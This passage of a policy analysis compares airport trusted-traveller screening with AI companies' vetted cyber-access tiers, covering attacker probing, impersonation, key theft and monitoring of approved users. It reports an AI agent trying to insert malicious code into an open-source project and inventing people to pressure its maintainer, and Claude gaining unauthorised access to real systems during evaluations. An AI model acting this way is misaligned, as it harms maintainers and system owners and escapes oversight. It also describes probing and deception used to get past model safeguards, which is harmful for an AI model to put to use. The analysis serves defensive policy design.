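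Stewart and Mueller had little data on how often each measure works, so they turned phrases such as "probably not" into probabilities. The 30 percent is therefore their judgement of what closer searches achieve. They do not readily endorse aviation security measures, however. In the same study, they concluded that air marshals and officers who look for suspicious behaviour cost far more than they are worth.

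They also reported that PreCheck had let the TSA employ over 1,500 fewer screeners and save $110 million in the 2016 financial year, which they presented as greater security at a lower cost. But this means the TSA took some of PreCheck's benefit as savings, whereas Jackson and colleagues had assumed that all the freed effort would go to screening other passengers more closely.

Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* quotes an earlier study by Stewart and Mueller that found a much smaller effect. Clearing half of passengers through PreCheck reduced the risk by an additional 0.056 percent for attacks by terrorist organisations and 0.021 percent for lone attackers. Stewart and Mueller estimated that existing security already reduced the risk by at least 98 percent, which left little room for improvement. Under their worst assumptions, PreCheck made security worse by about 0.1 percent.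 Clearing 75 percent of passengers gave slightly less benefit than clearing half, so enlarging the trusted group does not always help.

The computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson used records of guns that officers had found. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds the TSA May Have Missed Thousands of Firearms* (2020), officers found 4,432 firearms in carry-on bags in 2019. Jacobson attributed the increase since 2017 largely to PreCheck, which left officers in the ordinary lanes with fewer people to search. His analysis comes closer to testing the mechanism in the RAND model than Stewart and Mueller's estimates do. But the increase may only mean that more passengers were carrying guns, and a forgetful gun owner is easier to catch than someone who has hidden a weapon.

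Jacobson also estimated that officers had missed as many as 4,600 firearms, assuming they detected guns only in the ordinary lanes. If they did detect none in the trusted lane, an attacker who got into it could exploit a serious weakness.

Several of the favourable studies come from people who helped create PreCheck, and who know the system well but also have a stake in its success. Jacobson's research provided some of its technical foundations. Albert reviewed the programme's mathematics with Jacobson and Kenneth Fletcher, a former TSA official and a principal architect of PreCheck. *What airline passengers want most* (Chaffee, 2017) describes another study, co-written by one of the main designers of the TSA's screening system, that supports expanding such programmes.

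### If the saved effort goes nowhere

Jackson and colleagues always move the saved effort to other travellers. Their formula can also show what happens if an airport doesn't move it. The figures in the lower row of this table are again a new calculation, using the central case and a 75 percent cut:

| What happens to the saved effort | Leakage if no attacker applies | Leakage if all apply |
|---|---|---|
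| The airport moves it to the ordinary lanes | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| The airport doesn't move it | 20.0 | 34.1 |

Without the extra effort, the ordinary search still misses 20 percent of attackers. If all 100 attackers apply, 14 of the 70 who are rejected get through, as do about 20 of the 30 who are approved, for a total of about 34. Reducing scrutiny of approved users can't bring the total below 20, because the search becomes less thorough for approved attackers and stays the same for everyone else.

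Moving the saved screening effort to other passengers also lowers the standard the background check must meet. If the airport does this, a 75 percent cut in screening for approved passengers breaks even when the check rejects about 81 percent of attackers, even if every attacker applies. Otherwise, only a perfect check breaks even. The security gain in the RAND model comes entirely from moving effort, so the model supports trusted tiers for AI only if a company has screening effort it can move from approved users to others.

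### What an AI company could move

A classifier can check one user's requests without reducing its checks on others, unlike a human screener, who can work only one line at a time. Exempting approved users from the classifier therefore saves some computing but does not automatically make the classifier better for everyone else.

Human reviewers are more like airport screeners, because they can investigate only a limited number of suspicious accounts. If approved professionals caused most of the false alarms, a company could free a lot of reviewers' time by reviewing those professionals less. Participation would then mean the professionals' share of the flagged cyber work, which could be large even if they were a tiny share of all users. Air travel is similarly concentrated. Jackson and colleagues estimated that of about 119 million people who flew, 10 to 17 million frequent flyers made half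 of all trips.

But trusted tiers also need reviewers to read the applications, and Anthropic requires by default that its staff be able to review safety flags on approved users' traffic. Its Cyber Verification Program may therefore take more of the reviewers' time than it frees.

A more promising option is to block unapproved users more strictly. Suppose 10,000 penetration testers and 100 attackers ask a public model for exploits. A company that blocks all such requests stops 100 legitimate users for every attacker. Now suppose it approves 8,000 of the testers and, by mistake, 30 of the attackers. The remaining group has only about 29 legitimate users per attacker, so the company can justify blocking more of their requests.

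How much this gains depends on how many attackers the existing safeguards already stop. Jackson and colleagues found that a trusted lane stands up to infiltration better when the ordinary search is weak. Their formula gives these results for the central case if every attacker applies and the cut is 75 percent:

| Detection by the ordinary search | Leakage without the programme | Leakage with it |
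|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| 98.5% | 1.5 | 10.6 |

The last row uses the share of advanced offensive requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refused with its standard safeguards. So few of those requests succeeded that stricter blocking could stop few more, but a user of OpenAI's Daybreak Red could get 95 percent of them answered. If attackers succeeded as often as their requests did, blocking every request from everyone else would offset the added risk from the Red tier only if the check approved fewer than about 1.6 percent of attackers.

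This comparison is rough because a persistent attacker can rephrase a refused request. Stricter blocking could therefore achieve more than the refusal rate suggests, especially for requests whose blocks are easiest to get around.

OpenAI came close to combining the two measures in February 2026, when it introduced Trusted Access as part of an approach that included "enhancing baseline safeguards for all users". It did not say that checking professionals had made the stronger safeguards possible. Its August announcement of Daybreak Blue and Red describes what approved users gain and which controls still apply to them, but mentions no tightening for anyone else. Anthropic's description of its three tiers does not mention any tightening either, and each new version of Fable since June has blocked fewer of the general public's cyber requests.

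A trusted tier might still help indirectly. Without a way to get approval, professionals would press the company to loosen its safeguards for everyone, as cybersecurity leaders pressed the government when they protested against the suspension of Fable 5. A separate route for them may let the company keep its public safeguards stricter than it otherwise could. To show this, the company would have to publish how strict those safeguards were before and after it opened the tier.

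### What to keep after approval

AI companies can remove many of the blocks on approved users' requests and still monitor what those users do. Blocking a request stops a professional's work, but recording it usually doesn't. Airports have less choice about which scrutiny to lift, because most kinds of search require the passenger to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally store approved users' data. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval does not exempt customers from this by default. Anthropic uses the data to detect misuse.

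Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without data storage. They can join the Cyber Verification Program on the same terms until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Some of these customers may have good reasons for confidentiality, such as protecting clients' secrets. But if Anthropic lifts the blocks and keeps no records, it is much less likely to notice that someone has taken over an approved account. It could reasonably keep more of the blocks for these customers until that system is ready.

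RAND's limit on the cut in screening was meant to protect honest travellers from being used by someone else. Honest AI users also need protection from the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment, where the model pursues something its user did not intend. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer examines an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block destructive ones. Requiring this mode for Daybreak Red would be a sensible minimum, provided it lets authorised tests go ahead.

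### What defenders have achieved

Unless a company tightens its scrutiny elsewhere, a trusted tier is justified only if the work legitimate users do with it is worth more than the damage done by the extra attackers who get through.

In the central case with no effort moved, a 75 percent cut lets through 14 more of every 100 attackers. Suppose five attackers apply each year, each would do $10 million of damage if successful, and the company approves 1,000 defenders. The extra attackers would do about $7 million of damage a year on average, so the tier is worthwhile if each defender gains more than about $7,000 a year from it. All of these inputs are invented, but a gain of $7,000 is not implausible. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional attempts.

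For the public, the most valuable result is software with fewer flaws. Anthropic publishes the progress of its own search through open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted the following:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
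| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review. About 94 percent of the reviewed findings were real, but maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. People have to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair, and they cannot do this as fast as the models find flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, says some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

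Approving more people to find flaws in open-source code may therefore do little good for now. The results are better where an organisation can repair its own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the closest evidence of what restricted access adds, because the same organisation used a general model and then a restricted one. But it was not a controlled experiment, since the two versions of Firefox had different code and Mozilla may have put more effort into the later search.

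Organisations can also fix many vulnerabilities without access to restricted models. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning and repairing code, customers had used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic said these customers were faster than open-source projects mainly because they were fixing their own code. Public models would probably have provided some of the benefit that people attribute to trusted access, so only the remainder should count in favour of the trusted-access tier.

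Some security experts doubt the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details others would need to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The Firefox result suggests that it was better, but he is right that outsiders could not verify most of the early totals. Anthropic says that publishing the details would put users at risk until they have a patch.

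By September more of the records were public, and they supported part of this criticism. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list showed 202. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat these comparisons from the public list. The early totals of severe flaws relied on Claude's ratings and are probably too high.

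OpenAI's evidence is even less informative about the value of a trusted tier. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and Google has fixed the more serious one. It also reported finding over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. These findings show that the model is useful to defenders, but OpenAI's own staff made them without needing a trusted tier.

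A better measure would be the number of flaws that approved users fix, broken down by tier and compared with what similar organisations fix using public models. Penetration testers would need a different measure, such as the number of reported weaknesses that their clients later fix. OpenAI and Anthropic could ask for these numbers when users renew their access.

Anthropic could also spend more on the repairs. In August, it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, partly by automating scanning and patching. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which may speed up the writing of patches, but maintainers still need time to review each patch before they release it.

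## Preparing for attackers who seek trusted status

The calculations so far assume that an attacker takes a check once and passes or fails by chance. A real attacker may study the check first, take it several times, or avoid it by using the account of someone who has already passed.

### The Carnival Booth argument

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that using the Computer-Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) to choose which airline passengers to search would catch fewer terrorists than choosing them at random. They wrote the paper for a university course, eight months after the September 11 attacks.

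The attacker in their argument is a group that sends a member on an ordinary flight without a weapon to see whether staff search them more closely than usual. If staff do, the group tries someone else. Once it finds a member who repeatedly flies without extra searches, it sends that person on the real attack. Harmless tests of how a screening system classifies someone are called probing. The paper's title compares CAPS to a fairground booth, where anyone can step up and see whether they are a winner.

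Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers closely. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search catches 75 percent of armed attackers and a standard search catches 25 percent. If the airport picks the 8 percent at random, the share of attackers it catches is

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

Now suppose it picks 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random. A group that has fully learned the profile sends someone the profile never flags, so only the random selection can lead to a close search:

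0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

Chakrabarti and Strauss put the gap at four percentage points, but their own figures make it three.

More generally, if the profile flags a share C of the attackers who fly armed, the airport catches 26% + C ÷ 2 of them. This beats random selection only if C is more than 6%, meaning that the profile flags attackers more often than passengers in general. The group probes to prevent that.

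To find out how much probing a group would need, the researchers simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of trial flights. With a moderately good profile, attackers' risk scores averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers' averaged 30. With a very good one, the averages were 70 and 20. With either profile, four trial flights without a flag made profiling worse than random selection, and after six the profile no longer helped at all.

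### What the argument assumes

Chakrabarti and Strauss acknowledged that they had set the detection rates arbitrarily, but the break-even point stays at 6 percent as long as a close search is better than a standard one. Although the rates affect how much the airport loses, the loss cannot exceed six percentage points, because the profile selects only 6 percent of passengers.

The argument also depends on passengers knowing whether the system has flagged them. Before September 2001, CAPS affected only checked bags, which staff could examine out of sight. The FAA then extended it to searches of passengers and their hand luggage, which passengers can easily notice. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested hiding the result where possible, for example by sending flagged bags through a slower, more detailed scanner below the concourse.

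They also assumed that the profile stays the same between the trial flights and the attack, because the Justice Department reviewed it only periodically. If the airport changes the profile more often, the group's knowledge goes out of date sooner.

Finally, trial flights carry no risk for attackers in the paper's model, because police have no reason to arrest someone who is unarmed and not wanted for anything. The September 11 hijackers did take trial flights, according to a Newsweek report that the paper cites. But CAPPS still selected about half of the nineteen on the day of the attacks, so they either did not learn the profile from these flights or took them for another purpose.

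Chakrabarti and Strauss acknowledged the strongest objection to their own argument, which is that even a crude profile could flag many individual terrorists, "shrinking the viable pool of recruits" for an attack. They answered that the group needs only one person who gets through. Whether it has one depends on the size of the group and the quality of the profile. This table is a new calculation from their two sets of scores. It assumes that the members' scores are unrelated and that the group attacks even if the profile flags every member.

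| | Moderately good profile | Very good profile |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the profile flags | 29% | 83% |
| Detection of a lone attacker who does not probe | 40% | 67% |
| Chance that the profile flags everyone in a group of four | Under 1% | 47% |
| Detection of a group of four that probes perfectly | 26% | 49% |

Random selection catches 29 percent in every case. Against a group of four, the moderately good profile does worse than that, but the very good one does much better because the group often has nobody suitable to send. The group would need about fifteen members for the very good profile to do worse than random selection. Carnival Booth therefore gives good reason to worry about large groups and weak profiles, but it doesn't prove that profiling fails in general.

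AI companies face a similar range of attackers. An intelligence service may have many employees with convincing professional records, while a lone criminal has only their own record.

### The cost of probing

Applicants to a trusted tier have to know whether they have access, so the provider cannot hide the result of screening the way an airport can hide how it scans a bag. Applying to a tier to test its screening also differs in other ways from taking flights to test an airport's. This comparison uses Anthropic's rules for Defense Access.

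| | Trial flight | Application for Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Expense | A ticket | A paid plan |
| Identity the person reveals | Name and identity document | Photo ID and possibly a selfie, or a business registration |
| Time until the result | The same day | Two days, if Anthropic meets its target |
| Wait before another try | None | Seven days after a refusal |
| Benefit of passing | A better chance of a light search next time | The access itself |
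| What the operator can keep | A travel record | The whole application, including its evidence |

At that pace, one person could get about 40 decisions a year. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of approval on each application, independent of earlier decisions. An attacker who applied ten times would have a 65 percent chance of at least one approval. Keeping that chance to about 10 percent would require a 1 percent chance of approval on each application. But if the reviewer sees the earlier applications, the decisions need not be independent, and repeated attempts may count against the attacker, especially if the story changes.

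An attacker whose application is approved already has the access they wanted, so the AI company has no time to change its rules between the trial and the attack. But the attacker has to keep using the account to benefit from it, while a hijacker has to get past an airport checkpoint only once.

A model's safeguards are easier to probe than airport searches. Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed out that the only way to find out whether a scanner detects a bomb is to bring one, and anyone caught goes to prison. A user who sends a model a forbidden request usually just gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI developer that sent over twelve thousand test requests to see which would make Claude reveal its private reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but a few methods worked, and the developer used them in a larger campaign. The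 developer was trying to copy the model, not carry out a cyberattack, but this is a well-documented case of probing on a scale no group could manage with flights.

### Attackers who pose as professionals

Jackson and colleagues considered three ways terrorists could exploit a trusted-traveller programme. They could apply for trusted status, trick or force a trusted traveller into helping them, or recruit one. A trusted traveller might also turn to terrorism on their own. AI companies have faced similar, though not identical, problems in each case.

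The nearest parallel to a false application is a campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told the model they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They broke into a handful of the targets. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

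These operators deceived a model rather than a reviewer, and Anthropic did not open its Cyber Verification Program until seven months later, so the campaign did not test document checks. It does show that at least one state-backed group was willing to pose as testers, and why a company should not rely on a user's unsupported claim to be one.

Attackers have since targeted restricted models directly. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described groups that sought access to them through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal seeking an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. This is encouraging, but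 the finding excludes any misuse that Anthropic did not notice.

Jackson and colleagues proposed better background checks to counter false applications. But aviation specialists worry most about the "clean-skin" terrorist, someone with no criminal record who triggers no alarms. ASIS International's *Is It Really Possible to Trust Travelers?* describes this fear as the main reason the TSA took so long to offer lighter screening.

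An attacker may have both a clean record and experience of legitimate security work. One criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security role at another.

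Verifying such achievements more carefully would not help, because an attacker may well have earned them. Evidence about conduct would be more useful, such as a reference from a client who gave the applicant access to its systems and had no problems as a result. Even such a reference would not expose an attacker who had treated every client honestly.

### Honest users whose access someone steals

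The second danger in the RAND paper has a long history in aviation. In 1986, Nezar Hindawi hid a timed bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. A background check on her would have found nothing wrong. Jackson and colleagues also mention that the Provisional IRA forced people to carry weapons through security cordons in Northern Ireland. To guard against this, they propose keeping some screening for every trusted traveller.

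For AI companies, the equivalent is usually theft. Many customers connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use their account. Thieves look for keys left exposed in customers' software or steal them from customers' computers. In Anthropic's report, a lone political hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Members of a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic traced these keys to its customers' systems, not its own.

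A thief can sell the key or use the model at the owner's expense. The key also hides the thief's identity, because the activity appears to come from the owner. Like Hindawi's girlfriend, the owner is honest and does not know what is happening. A stolen trusted-tier account would be even more valuable, because the model would refuse fewer requests. None of these thefts involved coercion, and an attacker who can steal a key has little need to threaten its owner.

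### Insiders who misuse their access

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved someone in a position of trust. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access the day Anthropic announced it would give the model only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said they got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor.

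Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity work.

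The group benefited from a trusted person's position, which is the danger that Jackson and colleagues had in mind. But that person was a contractor, not an approved customer, and nobody reported an attack. Vetting customers does not cover this route. Anthropic had chosen the organisations in Project Glasswing with great care, yet the reported access came through one of its own suppliers. Contractors who can reach a restricted model need at least as thorough a check as the customers who use it.

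To catch trusted travellers who turn to terrorism after they are approved, Jackson and colleagues recommend repeating the background check once or twice a year, partly at unpredictable times. They thought that a terrorist who held trusted status for six months or more would be a serious concern. About half of attacks by international terrorist groups take more than a month to prepare, so a repeated check has some chance of catching the change before an attack. Repeated checks are also expensive. If the TSA ran a $100 check two or three times a year, it would cost about $250 per traveller a year.

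An approved AI user who turns malicious may need no preparation, because they already have access to the tools. Annual checks would come too late in many such cases. Asking each organisation to confirm its list of users every month would be cheaper and probably more useful, because people who have left or changed jobs would lose access quickly.

### Networks of false accounts

Other attackers rely on having many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic described services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Their customers included AI developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. TechInformed reported that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and immediately replaced any that Anthropic banned.

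In the September report, Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, and said that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after a ban. It also accused another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of running a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in making these accusations.

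These networks used general models, mostly to collect material for training other models. Similar networks would be much harder to build in a trusted tier, because if every account needs a different verified person or business, 5,000 accounts need 5,000 convincing identities. This is a strong argument for checking identity, even though a genuine passport is almost no evidence of honesty.

### Limiting what an attacker can gain

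No single defence covers all of these threats. The main ones work as follows:

| Defence | Against false applicants | Against stolen access | Against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys at login | No effect | Stop the use of a stolen password | No effect |
| Short-lived API keys | No effect | Limit how long a stolen key works | Limit use after an insider leaves |
| Seat limits | Limit the accounts from one wrong approval | Leave fewer accounts to steal | Leave fewer insiders |
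| Ban on resale | Gives grounds for removal | No effect | Gives grounds for removal |
| Linking related accounts | Exposes repeat applicants | Little effect | Makes it harder to return after a ban |
| Penalty for deception | May deter them from applying | No effect | Little effect |

Hardware keys, which OpenAI requires for individual users, protect well against stolen passwords, but a program that connects with an API key bypasses the login page. Anthropic so restricts API keys too. In its developer console, Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept none. Red Team and Specialized Access already require organisations to turn API keys off. Under the seven-day rule, the criminals who used a stolen key for three weeks would have had to steal at least two more. These restrictions create extra work for customers, who have to change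 how their software connects.

Anthropic enforces its limits of 75 and 25 users fairly strictly. Every administrator counts as a user, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the tier until it is back within the limit. An organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. These rules prevent a small testing firm from gradually extending its access to an entire company. Defense Access has no such limit by default, and on the Team plan it also covers people who do no security work. Anthropic could reduce the risk from insiders by letting these customers choose which of their users get access.

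A seat limit restricts how many accounts an organisation has but not how many people benefit from them, so Anthropic also forbids approved organisations to serve customers without permission and may remove those that do. Enforcing this ban depends on detecting resale. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of it, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail to do so. These checks fall on accounts that look suspicious, which might include those of an honest company whose staff share an unusual network.

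### Linking repeat applicants

Anthropic has learned to look for the organisation behind related suspicious accounts and act against all of those accounts together. It accepts only one application from each organisation, and OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation for its API. To enforce such rules, a company has to keep enough information about rejected applicants to recognise them later.

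Reviewers should look more closely at repeat applicants but not refuse them automatically. Anthropic advises people to reapply if they have stronger evidence or used the wrong account, so most repeat applicants are probably honest. A reviewer can learn more from the changes between two applications than from the fact that someone reapplied. A newly added certificate is a good sign, but a different employer and a different description of the same work would need an explanation.

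Keeping these records reduces users' privacy, especially if the records include selfies and passport copies, which are also valuable to thieves. A company could keep the decision, the reasons for it and a coded form of the document number, and delete the images after a fixed period.

### A penalty for deception

In the RAND model, an attacker who fails the background check joins the ordinary queue. Jackson and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since a terrorist who applied would risk arrest. When they added that risk to their simulations, the arrests themselves improved security only slightly, but even a modest deterrent effect helped much more.

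In their central case, with a 75 percent cut in screening and all 100 attackers applying, about 26 get through. By a new calculation, arresting a tenth of the rejected attackers would reduce that number by less than one. If fear of arrest persuaded half of the attackers to use the ordinary lanes instead of applying, only about 18 would get through.

ASIS International asked aviation specialists how to create such a deterrent. Erroll Southers, a security researcher whom President Obama had nominated to lead the TSA, favoured taking fingerprints in person, because terrorists might not want them on file. The article also raises the possibility of announcing that every rejected applicant's name will go to the FBI. Jackson warned that measures like these would also put off innocent travellers.

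An AI company should penalize an applicant only if it has proof of deliberate deception, such as a forged certificate or a stolen identity. It could then ban the person from all its products, keep a record of the case and report it to the police. It should also let the person contest the finding, since a victim of identity theft will look guilty at first. The company should not report every rejected applicant. In the earlier example, the check flagged 222 legitimate people for every attacker, and few honest researchers would apply if a refusal meant a police inquiry.

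Under Anthropic's instructions, rejected applicants must wait seven days, whatever the reason for rejection. Anthropic could set a longer wait for people who submit false evidence, and state the rule on the application form, without burdening honest applicants. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that an interview might deter terrorists. A video call with the head of each Red Team applicant's testing team would be practical, because these applicants are few and already name that person.

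Deterrence is less valuable if the attacker has an easy alternative. Jackson and colleagues worried that a terrorist who feared the background check might seek a job at the airport instead, where the check was weaker. Similarly, Anthropic reported that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

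### When an approved user proves to be an attacker

Even with these defences, a large programme will probably approve an attacker eventually. Jackson told ASIS International that supporters of trusted-traveller schemes had to accept this, and that one attacker in the trusted lane would not mean the programme was failing. In a joint paper, Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette warn that if politicians cannot respond rationally after such an attack, the programme may not be viable, whatever its benefits.

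In June 2026, a report of bypassed safeguards was enough to cause the suspension of Fable 5. An actual attack by an approved user would create far more pressure, which suggests that AI companies should take the warning seriously.

A company can prepare by deciding in advance how to respond if an attacker gains trusted status. It should be able to suspend the attacker's organisation within minutes and find every other user it approved on the same kind of evidence. It then has to choose which of those users to suspend while it investigates. For example, if the attacker used a forged certificate, the company could recheck everyone with a certificate from the same issuer and leave the rest of the tier open. Without a record of why it approved each user, it would have to suspend either all of them or almost none.

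## Monitoring approved users and checking some at random

A company can suspend an approved user for carrying out an attack only if it notices the attack. The application review will not reveal it, because the review covers the user only at the time of application. People change jobs, defenders sometimes become attackers, and a thief may be using an honest customer's account. In an email that one recipient posted on bubbles.town, OpenAI warned individual users that their more permissive access could make their accounts more attractive targets.

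An approved user's AI agent can also do harm the user never intended. OpenAI sees two risks in reduced safeguards, misuse and misalignment, and checking the user addresses only misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber classifiers tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent's operators were government testers who would have passed any background check.

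### One search per trip or a record of every request

An AI company can record every request and answer for as long as the user keeps the account. Its staff can therefore notice a suspicious sequence, such as scanning a business's network, writing an exploit and then copying out the business's files, even if each request would be normal for a penetration tester. They may also catch a later sign after missing the first. Airport staff, by contrast, examine a passenger for only a few minutes on each trip and can find only what the passenger is carrying that day, so a bomb they miss goes onto the aircraft.

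The company can record only the work that goes through its model. An attacker can get an exploit from the model and run it from another computer, or use an open-weight model for the step that would most reveal the attack. The company can also rarely confirm from the requests who owns the target.

Even a complete record is useful only if reviewers search the relevant parts of it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had overlooked some transcripts in that search, and in August it found a fourth case, which dated from January.

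Software has to check most of the requests from approved users. If 10,000 approved accounts each sent 100 requests a day, and an automatic monitor wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. A small team couldn't investigate that many, so it would have to choose which accounts to examine closely.

### The square-root rule

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows how to make this choice under simple assumptions. One of N accounts belongs to an attacker, and account i is the attacker's with probability pᵢ. Reviewers draw one account at a time, keep no record of past draws, and always recognise the attacker's account when they draw it.

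If each draw has probability qᵢ of landing on account i, the reviewers need 1 ÷ qᵢ draws on average to reach it. They don't know which account is the attacker's, so the expected number of draws is an average over all accounts, weighted by risk:

p₁ ÷ q₁ + p₂ ÷ q₂ + … + p_N ÷ q_N

The q's add up to 1, so drawing one account more often means drawing others less often. A small increase in qᵢ shortens the expected search by about pᵢ ÷ qᵢ² times that increase. At the best allocation, pᵢ ÷ qᵢ² is the same for every account, because otherwise the reviewers could shorten the search by moving draws from accounts where it is small to accounts where it is large. This means qᵢ must be proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

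In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist would face three times as many checks.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts carry half the risk and the other 9,900 carry the rest, with the risk split equally within each group. Each of the 100 is then 99 times as risky as each of the others, so it gets about ten times as many draws under the square-root rule.

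| Rule for drawing accounts | Share of draws spent on the 100 risky accounts | Average draws if the attacker is one of them | Average draws if not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to risk | 50% | 200 | 19,800 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 9% | about 1,100 | about 10,900 | about 6,000 |

Picking accounts to check at random, with odds proportional to their risk, works no better overall than picking them uniformly. It quickly finds an attacker among the risky accounts, but it wastes many checks on risky accounts that the reviewers have already examined. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reports that Press later argued, for this reason, that racial profiling catches terrorists no better than uniform random checks.

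The square-root rule also works well when the risk estimates are wrong. If all 10,000 accounts were actually equally risky, it would need about 10,800 draws on average, only 8 percent more than uniform drawing. Drawing in proportion to the mistaken estimates would need about 19,600.

Press extended the rule to reviews that sometimes miss the attacker. If a review of account i recognises an attacker with probability sᵢ, the chance of selecting the account for review should be proportional to the square root of pᵢ ÷ sᵢ. Accounts where misuse is harder to recognise should therefore be reviewed more often. For example, an attack may be much harder to spot among a testing firm's exploits than in a hospital's account. If a review is a quarter as likely to catch an attacker at the testing firm, the firm should get twice as many reviews as a hospital of equal risk.

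### Keeping records of past reviews

An AI company can record which accounts it has reviewed, so its reviewers can examine each account once, starting with the riskiest. In the example, they would reach the attacker after about 2,550 reviews on average, less than half as many as under the square-root rule. Records also limit the extra reviews that bad estimates cause. Even if the estimates were useless, the reviewers would need only about 5,000 reviews on average.

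If reviews can miss an attacker, an account that passes one review may still belong to an attacker. Each clean review makes another review of the same account less likely to find anything, until checking a new account becomes the better choice. Suppose every review has a 50 percent chance of recognising the attacker, independent of earlier reviews. The reviewers should then examine each of the 100 risky accounts seven times before turning to the others, because it takes seven halvings to cancel out a 99-fold difference in risk. In practice, a reviewer who rereads the same requests will probably make the same mistake, so a repeat review should cover new activity or go to a different person.

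A clean review also goes out of date, since someone could steal the account the next day. A company could lower an account's estimated risk after each clean review and let it rise again over time. Some events should raise the estimate immediately, such as a change of ownership or a sudden burst of activity from a new country.

### How quickly the attacker will act

The square-root rule minimises the average time to find an attacker. *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) argues that this is the wrong goal for an airport, because a terrorist has to board only once. Staff need to stop the first attempt, so they should search as many of the riskiest passengers as they have time for. In Meng's example, an airport can search 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes 15 percent of the time if staff search the riskiest 220, 34 percent under the square-root rule and 75 percent if they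 choose uniformly at random.

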